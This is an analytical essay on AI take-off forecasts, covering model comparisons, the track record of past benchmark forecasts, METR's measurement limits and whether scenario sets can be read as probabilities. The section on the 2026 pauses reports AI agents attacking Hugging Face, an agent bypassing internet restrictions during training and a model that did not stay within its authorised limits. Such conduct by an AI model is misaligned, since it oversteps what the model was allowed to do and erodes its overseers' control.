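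The 18-month take-off comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the initial speed of progress to reproduce it. He calls such figures judgements and also tries a 36-month take-off.

### Which inputs produce the fast tail?

The models differ in how they produce a short take-off and in what their ranges describe.

| Model | What makes take-off fast | Main judgements | Published range |
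|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | A small gap in effective compute, a jump in spending, or research that AI has already largely automated | The size of the gap and the adjustments made by eye | 0.8 to 12.5 years for take-off, from the 10th to the 90th percentile |
| *GATE* | High returns to research, cheap expansion and a low compute requirement | The planner's foresight and the settings chosen by the user | Depends on the settings |
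| AI Futures Project | A large, growing speed-up in coding, followed by rapid improvement in research taste | Current speed-ups, the value of taste and each forecaster's adjustments | In August, from about 3 years to 43 years wide for the Automated Coder's arrival, depending on the forecaster |
| Gan | Fast progress at the start, growing compute and stronger feedback | The 18-month length itself | 18 months, with a 36-month alternative |

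Forecasters revise some of the judgements in response to evidence in ways that are hard to check. In April, Kokotajlo (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need at 80% success from three years to one, because of the "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6. With his median estimate of a four-month doubling time, that change alone would bring the forecast date forward by about six months.

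### Are the models independent?

Agreement between these models would be stronger evidence if different people had built them from different data. Davidson extended an approach based on biological comparisons that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, and *GATE* draws on the same work to connect compute with automation. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Epoch also coded Davidson's model and ran its simulations before building *GATE*.

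Kokotajlo and Lifland both commented on Davidson's report. In a companion post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson credits Kokotajlo with writing most of the section on the framework. Cotra also gave Davidson feedback. She now works at METR, whose time horizons and Anthropic investigation influenced the AI Futures forecasts.

The models also share gaps. Davidson's model and *GATE* have no separate input for data, and the AI Futures model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. If a shortage of useful training data slowed research, none of the three would capture it, and averaging their results would not correct the omission.

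Kokotajlo's methods for predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive gave nearly the same answer. He was struck that they did so "independently", but he chose the inputs for each one, and the methods rely on the same projection of how quickly AI capability will grow. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results. Lifland, however, looked at the simple coding model's results before choosing his inputs.

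*GATE* still differs from the AI Futures model in including investment decisions, and Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts differ widely even though they use the same equations. But treating all of these forecasts as independent evidence for a fast take-off would exaggerate the strength of that evidence. The field is small, and Sarma and colleagues thank both Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback on their review. They recommend that outside researchers test the central assumptions and compare predictions with outcomes, as happens with climate and economic models, and that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

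### Criticisms and replies

One dispute is about how complex these models should be. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model as it stood in February. Extra parameters can represent more of the research process, but they also make a model harder to understand and easier to fit to chance patterns. METR's main example is the parameter that controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

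The AI Futures Project largely accepted this point in August. It called disagreement about that parameter a "huge" weakness of the time horizon method, and added the methods based on coding speed and revenue. The coding method depends much less on the parameter, but it also depends on how much AI helps programmers, and available estimates of that range from almost nothing to fourfold.

In a detailed review of Davidson's model on the LessWrong forum, Kannegieter gives five independent arguments for longer median timelines. Davidson had already assigned long take-offs a higher probability than his simulation produced, but his personal median of three years was almost the same as the simulated one.

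A more recent objection is that the models rely on data from artificially tidy tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the test results suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implies.

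The AI Futures Project no longer relies only on time horizons, so this criticism does not refute its whole forecast. But METR's finding of a twofold acceleration also comes from well-specified tests. Naam uses little evidence from Anthropic because the company has not released comparable records, while the November forecast relies heavily on Anthropic. Both sides could therefore be right about the companies they studied. Records of real tasks at Anthropic, or a METR investigation at OpenAI, would help settle the question.

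For now, outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence for the November forecast. Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's published report because, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said, it was proprietary and could help competitors. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mother Jones, one sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra called for far more concrete evidence.

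People who accept METR's finding still disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their hurried analysis may contain errors but think these are very unlikely to change its main conclusions.

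## Have outcomes stayed inside the forecast ranges?

Several forecasts of AI progress have missed, mostly because language models scored higher on tests than forecasters expected. Other forecasts were close, and a few predicted faster progress than occurred. The record is short and consists largely of forecasts of test scores one to three years ahead, so it is better evidence about the middle of the forecast ranges than about their tails.

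### The 2021 MATH forecast

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes the first round of a contest that Steinhardt's research group opened in August 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, gave a full probability distribution for the best score on each of four AI tests at the end of June in each of the next four years.

One of the tests was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best AI system scored 6.9% on it when the contest began. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, and they did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. Steinhardt thought these forecasts were too optimistic. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, far in the upper tail of the forecasters' distribution.

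The timing was partly luck, since the 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution could be, which may have made the forecasts too narrow. But Eli Lifland, who entered his own forecast, thought there was a 90% chance the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, to predict the score for 2026 with no such limit. The group gave roughly a 75% chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% four years later.

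The forecasters could have seen from earlier tests that scores can rise quickly. One commenter on Steinhardt's post points to LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. A low first score on a new test can reflect how few people have tried it as much as what models are able to do.

Scores on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, also rose into the far tail of the forecast, reaching about 68% against a predicted 57.1%. Progress on video recognition was somewhat faster than forecast. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast only on the fourth test, which measures how reliably systems classify images that someone has altered to mislead them.

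Steinhardt entered the second round himself. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, was slightly better than his, but Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU by a wide margin. The MMLU result was unremarkable in the other two forecasts, so Hypermind's miss was at least partly due to how its forecasters had set their range.

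### What the 2022 tournament got right and wrong

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides a larger sample. It brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were specialists in fields such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved.

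The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI outcomes that then happened. QuALITY tests reading comprehension. The last row refers to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
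| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters' early forecasts for MATH were worse. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, which AI passed a year before the target date. Steinhardt attributes this to the 50.3% result, which they had not predicted. They raised their forecasts in the final stage, once they had more time to take the result into account, but not by enough.

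The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so their mistakes on AI did not come from a general habit of underestimating new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and specialists 600,000.

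Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy substantially, but it still did not beat extending the trend. These results support using trends as a starting point, but not for judging unlikely events, because a rule that always predicts no change scores well until a change happens.

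### Two forecasts of spending that did not overlap

Some XPT questions were about the inputs to AI progress, including how much developers would spend on computing power for their largest AI experiment. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared the answers with the inputs to Epoch AI's 2023 model of when transformative AI might arrive.

| | Epoch AI | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
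|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million in 2023 | $35 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2024 |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91.4% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Median date of transformative AI in Epoch's model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Epoch AI's range for spending growth does not overlap with either of the others, and Hadshar finds that this input contributed most to the differences between the final dates. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's are 80% intervals, whereas the XPT ones run from the median forecaster's 5th percentile to their 95th. The XPT growth rates are also averages over 2024 to 2050, so they could include fast early growth followed by a plateau.

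Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, allows a rough check. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for the hardware of the time, the run would have taken about 350 million chip-hours. At $1 to $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost $350 million to $700 million.

Applied to the costs in the table, the superforecasters' growth rates give at most $39 million for 2025, and Epoch AI's give $108 million to $220 million. Both are probably too low, but the superforecasters' figure is too low by a factor of at least nine. A later plateau in spending would not make their forecast accurate either. At 11% annual growth, spending of $35 million would reach about $530 million in 2050, and xAI may have spent that much by 2025.

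The superforecasters expected little growth. Some observed that the cost of the largest runs had stayed near $10 million for several years. Others cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or research from DeepMind suggesting that developers lacked enough data to train much larger models. These were sensible reasons to give a slowdown some weight, but the superforecasters were wrong to give almost none to the possibility that spending would take off. A few participants did raise that possibility, pointing to competition between rich companies, rivalry between the US and China, and AI that could run its own experiments.

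Even so, the XPT forecasters did not believe the dates their own inputs produced. In the model, the superforecasters' inputs gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when organisers asked them directly, they said 3.75%. The experts' figures were 65% and 16%. Correcting the spending forecast alone would therefore not have resolved the disagreement.

### How recent forecasts have done

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer to the actual results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the year's best results. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3 where it had a result.

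| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters erred in both directions. Scores rose about 1.7 times as much as forecast on Cybench, but only a little over half as much on SWE-bench Verified. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters also underestimated growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated how prominent AI would become as a public issue.

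In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years before the median forecast.

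That miss is smaller than it sounds. One reader pointed out that the set had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each but three between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total solved by AI. With so few problems, a system whose true success rate was anywhere from about 15% to 58% could plausibly have scored five. The panel also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, so the early result was unsurprising given their forecasts.

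The panel's 2026 forecasts for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success, were also low. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best figure was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, experts predicted a median of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

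The experts' median implies that the record will rise by only about 10% over the remaining seven and a half months. If the record doubled every seven months, as METR originally found, it would end the year at about 6.6 hours. If it doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo now assumes, it would end the year at nearly 12. The median expert also gave only a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, but the seven-month trend would reach that length in early 2027. A result well above a median can still fall inside a forecaster's 90% interval.

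The OECD's curves do have upper and lower edges. In the earlier worked example, all four curves gave 52 minutes for May 2026, less than a third of the measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. Even the accelerating curve would not have reached that figure until about April 2027. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, which could explain part of the gap, but the previous record of 1.5 hours was also above every curve.

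The 2030 result could still fall inside the OECD's range, because the accelerating curve rises so steeply later. But so far, a planner who used the curves to decide when to act would have been almost a year behind.

The UK's 2023 scenarios are harder to test because they describe 2030 but include no expected AI capabilities for the years before. But the Government Office for Science raised its whole capability scale for the 2026 edition, so it evidently no longer considered the bottom of the old scale a useful test.

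People who follow AI professionally have had to revise forecasts just as quickly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR researcher writes that the software engineering predictions they made for the year on 14 January already seemed "much too conservative" a month later.

### Why METR may be unable to measure a fast take-off

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate of Mythos Preview's time horizon at 50% success was already at that limit.

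The limit comes from how METR calculates a time horizon. METR gives an AI system tasks of many lengths and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, that length is beyond anything METR has tested, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

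Suppose, for example, that the ten longest tasks each take 16 hours and the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. A system that solves eight of them has odds of four to one at 16 hours, which puts its time horizon at 64 hours. If it solves nine, the odds are nine to one and the time horizon is 144 hours. One extra success more than doubles the estimate, and if the system solves all ten, these tasks set no upper limit on the estimate.

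METR could add longer tasks, but it would also have to measure how long they take people, and a single attempt at a 160-hour task occupies an expert for a month. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it may exceed the length of the new tasks soon after METR finishes preparing them. This is a general problem, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often become too easy within two years of release.

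For the fast tail, the measurements could therefore end just before they become most useful. Under the OECD's rules, the accelerating curve in the worked example reaches 16 hours after about 30 months. The steady curve is then at about 8 hours, and a twofold gap is easy to mistake for the effect of one unusually good model. By mid-2030 the curves differ by a factor of 155, but METR's current tasks could not measure the difference.

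The 80% measure will remain usable for longer. If the same 16-hour limit applies and progress continues at the four-month pace, AI will reach it around February 2027. After that, officials will need other evidence, such as records of how quickly AI companies complete their own research. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies develop standard ways to track this, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

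### When progress was slower than forecast

Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted. Kokotajlo reports that when the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for that year, events had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, developments that the scenario places a year apart would happen about 18 months apart, and the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028.

Others thought in 2025 that progress was falling short of the fastest forecasts. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the author's probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Lifland also moved his dates later, after readers criticised his model.

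In 2026, the AI Futures Project reversed direction and moved its dates earlier. Between January and April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, both medians were earlier still. Both men had reasonably moved their forecasts later because progress was slower in 2025, but that turned out to be weak evidence about progress in 2026.

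A single scenario that runs too fast is a less serious failure than a forecast range that misses the outcome. *AI 2027* is one detailed story, written with the knowledge that events would differ from it. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside it, gives a distribution with a substantial chance of superhuman coding in 2027 that also allows for later dates. Slower progress in 2025 made the story less likely but did not contradict that distribution.

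### The 2026 pauses

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast assumes that neither governments nor companies slow AI down. OpenAI slowed its AI development more than once in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its training after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

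The next month, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

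These events make the forecast harder to use, but they do not prove it wrong, because it applies only to a world without such pauses. A two-week pause at one company hardly changes a forecast date several years away, but a pause with no fixed end could.

Planners who adjust the forecast for such pauses should adjust fast futures more than slow ones. OpenAI paused because capable agents had done something dangerous, and such incidents are more likely when AI improves quickly. Suppose 20% of a model's runs reach some milestone in 2027, and an incident would delay half of those runs by a year. The chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 then falls to 10%, while the slower runs are unaffected. A forecast that leaves out company responses can therefore overstate the chance of very fast progress, even if it describes the technology correctly.

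Decision-makers could also dismiss warnings, as they do in the UK's Take-Off scenario because they fear losing a race with China. The 2026 pauses are evidence that at least one leading company will sometimes stop. But stopping then set it back by weeks or months, so the pauses are weaker evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

### What a few results can show about the tails

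The four AI results from the XPT look like very strong evidence against the superforecasters. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 32,000. But they were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised scores on all four. In the extreme case, where the least likely outcome always brings the other three with it, the chance of all four is simply the chance of that one, 2.3% or about one in 43. A result that unlikely still counts against the forecasts, though it could be bad luck. For the specialists, the same calculation gives a range from one in 500 to one in 12.

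The choice of questions also affects the record. People tend to create tests, and forecast scores on them, when AI is doing badly and has plenty of room to improve. Fewer people ask whether a weakness will persist, as it did with the altered images in Steinhardt's contest. A record made up mostly of new tests will therefore overstate how often AI improves faster than forecast.

Small probabilities are especially hard to check. If a forecaster gives each of many independent events a 1% chance and none of them happen, it still takes about 300 events to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The XPT has 38 resolved questions, only some about AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed an earlier set of 111 AI questions on Metaculus, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge calibration, meaning whether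 events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

Accuracy on short-term questions does not yet show whose long-term views to trust, either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between XPT participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of risks by 2100. Some accurate forecasters thought catastrophe was likely, and others thought it very unlikely.

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. Such a statement would favor the specialists' forecast by a factor of nine, but its absence would favor the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of only 1.09, which is almost no evidence about which group had judged the fast tail better.

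## Can a set of scenarios be read as a probability distribution?

Readers could treat a set of scenarios as a probability distribution if each scenario were an independent random draw from all possible futures. The share with a fast take-off would then be an estimate of the probability of a fast take-off, and a larger set would give a better estimate.

Suppose a fast take-off has a 5% chance. A single draw misses it with probability 0.95, and n independent draws all miss it with probability 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one take-off, 0.95ⁿ can be no more than 0.05, which requires

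n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

or 59 scenarios. For an outcome with a 1% chance, the same calculation gives 299.

| Independent draws | Chance of including a 5% outcome | Chance of including a 1% outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Including a tail outcome takes far fewer draws than estimating its probability. A set of 59 draws would contain about three take-offs on average, but about one such set in five would contain one or none. Estimating the 5% probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take about 1,800 draws.

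This standard, by which five scenarios look far too few, doesn't apply to the UK's set because chance played no part in the selection. Officials deliberately chose Take-Off and rejected other futures.

### What goes into a large ensemble

The biggest collections of climate scenarios look more like random samples. IIASA (2022), an international research institute in Austria, hosts the 3,131 scenarios collected for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. That many independent draws would have a more than 95% chance of including a one-in-a-thousand outcome.

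But modelling teams submitted these scenarios in response to an open call. The scenarios had to come from peer-reviewed journals or approved reports, and the global ones had to start from reasonable figures for emissions and energy. Most came from projects that compare models, and the roughly 95 model families supplied an average of 33 scenarios each.

If each family were an independent draw, the collection would be large enough to capture an outcome with a 5% probability but would have only a 62% chance of including one with a 1% probability. This overstates its coverage, because some families cover a single country or sector, and many teams start from the same projections of population and economic growth. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026) calls such ensembles "an unstructured, serendipitous collection of evidence".

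Researchers also build on earlier scenarios. According to the IPCC, they used one of its 1992 scenarios, IS92a, as the preferred reference for later studies of how to limit emissions. The IPCC warns that this reuse may have shaped the distribution of scenarios in the literature. A cluster around IS92a could therefore reflect how often researchers reused it more than how likely it was.

A standard formula shows how much such overlap matters. If the errors of any two scenarios have a correlation of ρ, averaging n scenarios reduces the error only as much as averaging

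n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a hundred scenarios are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of scenarios is worth more than ten.

AI scenario writers learn from each other too. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, its team joined an informal network whose members regularly criticised each other's scenarios, and took early ideas from Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. This probably improved the scenarios, but it also made them less independent.

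Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, use one language model to simulate a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. They point out that human panels are also small and hand-picked, and that a dominant member can sway the result. The simulated experts argue with each other, but a gap in the model's knowledge could affect all five.

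### Missing extremes

When scenarios copy one another, an ensemble is less informative than its size suggests. Choosing which scenarios to include can also remove a tail completely. The IPCC left outlying "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios out of its set of 40 emission scenarios, so nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster by counting how many of the 40 contain one.

Sometimes outcomes are excluded before modelling starts. The Tyndall Centre's *Lessons from two decades of energy scenario development* (2026), which draws on a workshop, links the boundaries of energy scenarios to how organisations commission and frame them, and to institutional bias towards the status quo. For example, a company that commissions scenarios to plan next year's investment may not ask for one in which its market disappears.

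McCollum and colleagues have urged energy modellers to explore extremes more systematically. This would help ensembles cover more of the possible outcomes, but it would make counting scenarios an even less reliable way to estimate probabilities. If a team adds ten extreme runs to 90 ordinary ones, 10% of the ensemble is extreme only because the team chose to add that many.

### More runs of the same model

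Monte Carlo runs avoid some of these problems because a computer draws their inputs at random. If 5% of 10,000 independent runs contain some outcome, the sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points either way. With a million runs, it falls to 0.04. More runs give a more precise estimate of what the model's equations and input distributions imply, but they can't show whether those equations and distributions are right.

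Differences between models can matter more than anything a modeller varies within one. The IPCC (2007) describes research on low water levels in the River Thames that combined several sources of uncertainty, including future emissions, global climate models and models of the river. Differences between the global climate models contributed the most uncertainty. Running only one of those models, even thousands of times, would not have revealed it.

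Adding random shocks does not necessarily help either. Ross and Ross's framework has 15 factors with three states each, which allows more than 14 million combinations, and it randomly disturbs the links between factors. But in each run the factors still settle into a stable combination or a repeating cycle. Ross and Ross acknowledge that the framework doesn't represent a break in which the system stops settling.

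The climate scientist David Stainforth and colleagues have argued that an ensemble gives a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty. If every run is a real possibility, the range of possible futures is at least as wide as the range of the runs. This supports using an ensemble to show that an outcome deserves attention, but not to dismiss an outcome because no run contains it.

### Should experts assign probabilities?

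Climate researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether to put probabilities on emission scenarios. The IPCC assigned no probabilities to its 40 scenarios and said that none was the most likely or a best guess.

Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that the world could not combat global warming without first assessing how likely it was. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all possible outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Nakicenovic had led the work on the IPCC's scenarios.

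The practical argument for Schneider's position is that officials have to act, so if experts refuse to give probabilities, officials will supply their own, without the techniques experts can use to control well-known biases. For example, an official who had just read a vivid story about runaway AI might overestimate the likelihood of that scenario because it came easily to mind.

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues argued in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004) that climate policy faces deep uncertainty, in which people do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or how to value the results. Asking experts for probabilities in these conditions could produce numbers that describe the world poorly and lead governments to prepare for too few outcomes.

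Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Lempert and colleagues cite researchers who estimated climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, by comparing a simple model with temperatures since 1856. Their estimate had a much wider spread than the IPCC's range at the time. Lempert and colleagues were more sceptical of similar calculations for emissions, because the economic and technological forces behind them can change, and the 21st century may differ from the 20th in important ways.

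They also worried that decision-makers would find expert probabilities most credible when the numbers fitted their existing values. Publishing a number may therefore not settle an argument. A minister who opposes AI regulation could accept a 3% estimate of take-off and reject a 12% one, regardless of which had better evidence.

Lempert and colleagues still saw a use for probabilities in comparing policies. For example, one policy may beat another whenever the chance of take-off exceeds 12%, and this can be true even if nobody knows the actual chance. Readers easily mistake the 12% for an estimate of how likely take-off is, which is an example of what the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called "misplaced concreteness".

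Probability estimates for transformative AI can be unsettled. The XPT superforecasters' inputs implied a far higher chance than they gave when asked directly, and a planner who saw only the direct answer would not have known this.

### How readers fill in the missing numbers

Readers can still infer probabilities from scenarios published without them. Schneider's *The worst-case scenario* recounts that the team behind the IPCC's scenarios could not agree on likelihoods and called the scenarios "equally sound". Other climate researchers then assumed that 35 of the scenarios were equally likely to calculate the probability of different amounts of warming.

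Treating AI scenarios as equally likely produces odd results. One of the five scenarios in the UK's 2026 set has the top capability score, which would make such capable AI 20% likely. In the first edition, two of the five did, which would make it 40% likely. Progress accelerates in one of the OECD's four classes of scenario, which would make acceleration 25% likely. These numbers depend on how the future was divided into scenarios, and splitting one scenario in two would raise the apparent probability of the outcome it describes.

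Some guides to scenario planning encourage reading a set of scenarios as a probability distribution. *Scenario planning*, a LessWrong post, reports guidelines that call for scenarios of roughly equal probability. Such a rule would allow three scenarios with probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40%, but not 1%, 10% and 89%. This may suit a business that wants to spread its attention evenly, but it would exclude most tail outcomes.

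Another common approach is to ask whether a scenario is plausible instead of how probable it is. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, points out that this change will not stretch people's thinking if they interpret the two words similarly. A workshop that discards "implausible" futures may then discard the same ones it would have discarded as improbable.

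Adding detail to a story makes it seem more probable to most people, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Take-Off includes automated research, hidden goals, a merger of leading US companies and the nationalisation of AI in China. If each of these had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%. A detailed story also makes it harder to imagine other routes to the same outcome, so a reader could overestimate this version of take-off and underestimate take-off in general.

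Morgan argues in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System* that probabilities can apply to a region of a forecast chart but not to a single line, because the future will almost certainly not follow any exact line. For AI, it likewise makes little sense to ask how likely the UK's version of Take-Off is. A forecaster could instead estimate the chance that AI research becomes at least ten times faster within two years, and then the share of those futures that would involve hidden goals.

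### The quarrel over RCP8.5

A scenario's label can also affect how likely people think it is. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report used four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). Each is labelled with the extra energy that changes in the atmosphere would trap in 2100, in watts per square metre (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5). Researchers chose them to span different levels of warming, not to represent equally likely futures.

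Many studies nevertheless described RCP8.5, the highest pathway, as business as usual. Schneider had already used the same phrase for the highest of the earlier IPCC scenarios. Critics objected that RCP8.5 required an implausible expansion of coal, so studies that presented it as the expected future exaggerated the likely damage. Defenders replied that total emissions had so far stayed close to the pathway, and that warming could release more carbon from forests and soils than expected.

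Later work has mostly supported the critics on likelihood. The IPCC's *Scenarios and Modelling Methods* explains that only one of the five newer storylines reaches similar emissions, and it combines heavy fossil fuel use with no climate policy. Since many countries now have climate policies, such high emissions have become unlikely. The dispute has also spread to other scenarios. In *Constructing Climate Catastrophism*, Pielke criticises SSP3-7.0, in which global coal use more than triples between 2023 and 2100.

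An unlikely scenario can still be useful. An engineer designing a sea wall may want to know what would happen under very high emissions, even if such emissions are unlikely. But it is a mistake to present the result as what will happen without further action. The same mistake is easy to make with AI scenarios, because a baseline without new policy can look like a prediction. Mowshowitz's concern that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome is similar to the complaint about RCP8.5.

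### Why assign probabilities anyway?

The dispute over the RCP8.5 pathway is a good argument for publishing at least rough probabilities. Its creators were cautious and gave no probability, which left room for other researchers to call it business as usual, a misleading label. If the creators had given it a low probability, that label would have been harder to use.

*Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* estimates how likely each climate scenario is by comparing its emissions with those in probabilistic runs of economic models. It uses five sets of simulations from four models and finds that SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, is unlikely in the second half of the century. Four models are a small sample, and they could share a mistake. But even a rough result like this would help a city decide whether to base its main plan on the scenario or use it only as an extreme test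 case.

Probabilities also make forecasts easier to check, because forecasters can't measure the error in a scenario they called only "possible." Morgan describes how the US Energy Information Administration kept bringing forward the year when it expected China to use more energy than the United States, and China did so even sooner. He suggests that forecasters compare old forecasts with results and use the errors to set the width of new ranges.

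Morgan also argues that ordinary people can handle uncertainty, since they already use rain forecasts, hurricane maps and betting odds. But a weather service can check thousands of forecasts and correct a method that predicts rain too often. A fast take-off may happen only once or not at all, so AI forecasters can't correct its probability in the same way.

That limits how much confidence anyone should have in the number, but some numbers are still better justified than others. A forecaster can show that a probability follows from stated assumptions, say which assumption matters most, and revise the number when evidence arrives. The OECD and UK teams, which gave no likelihoods for their AI scenarios, could do this for broad outcomes without claiming to know the odds of each detailed scenario.

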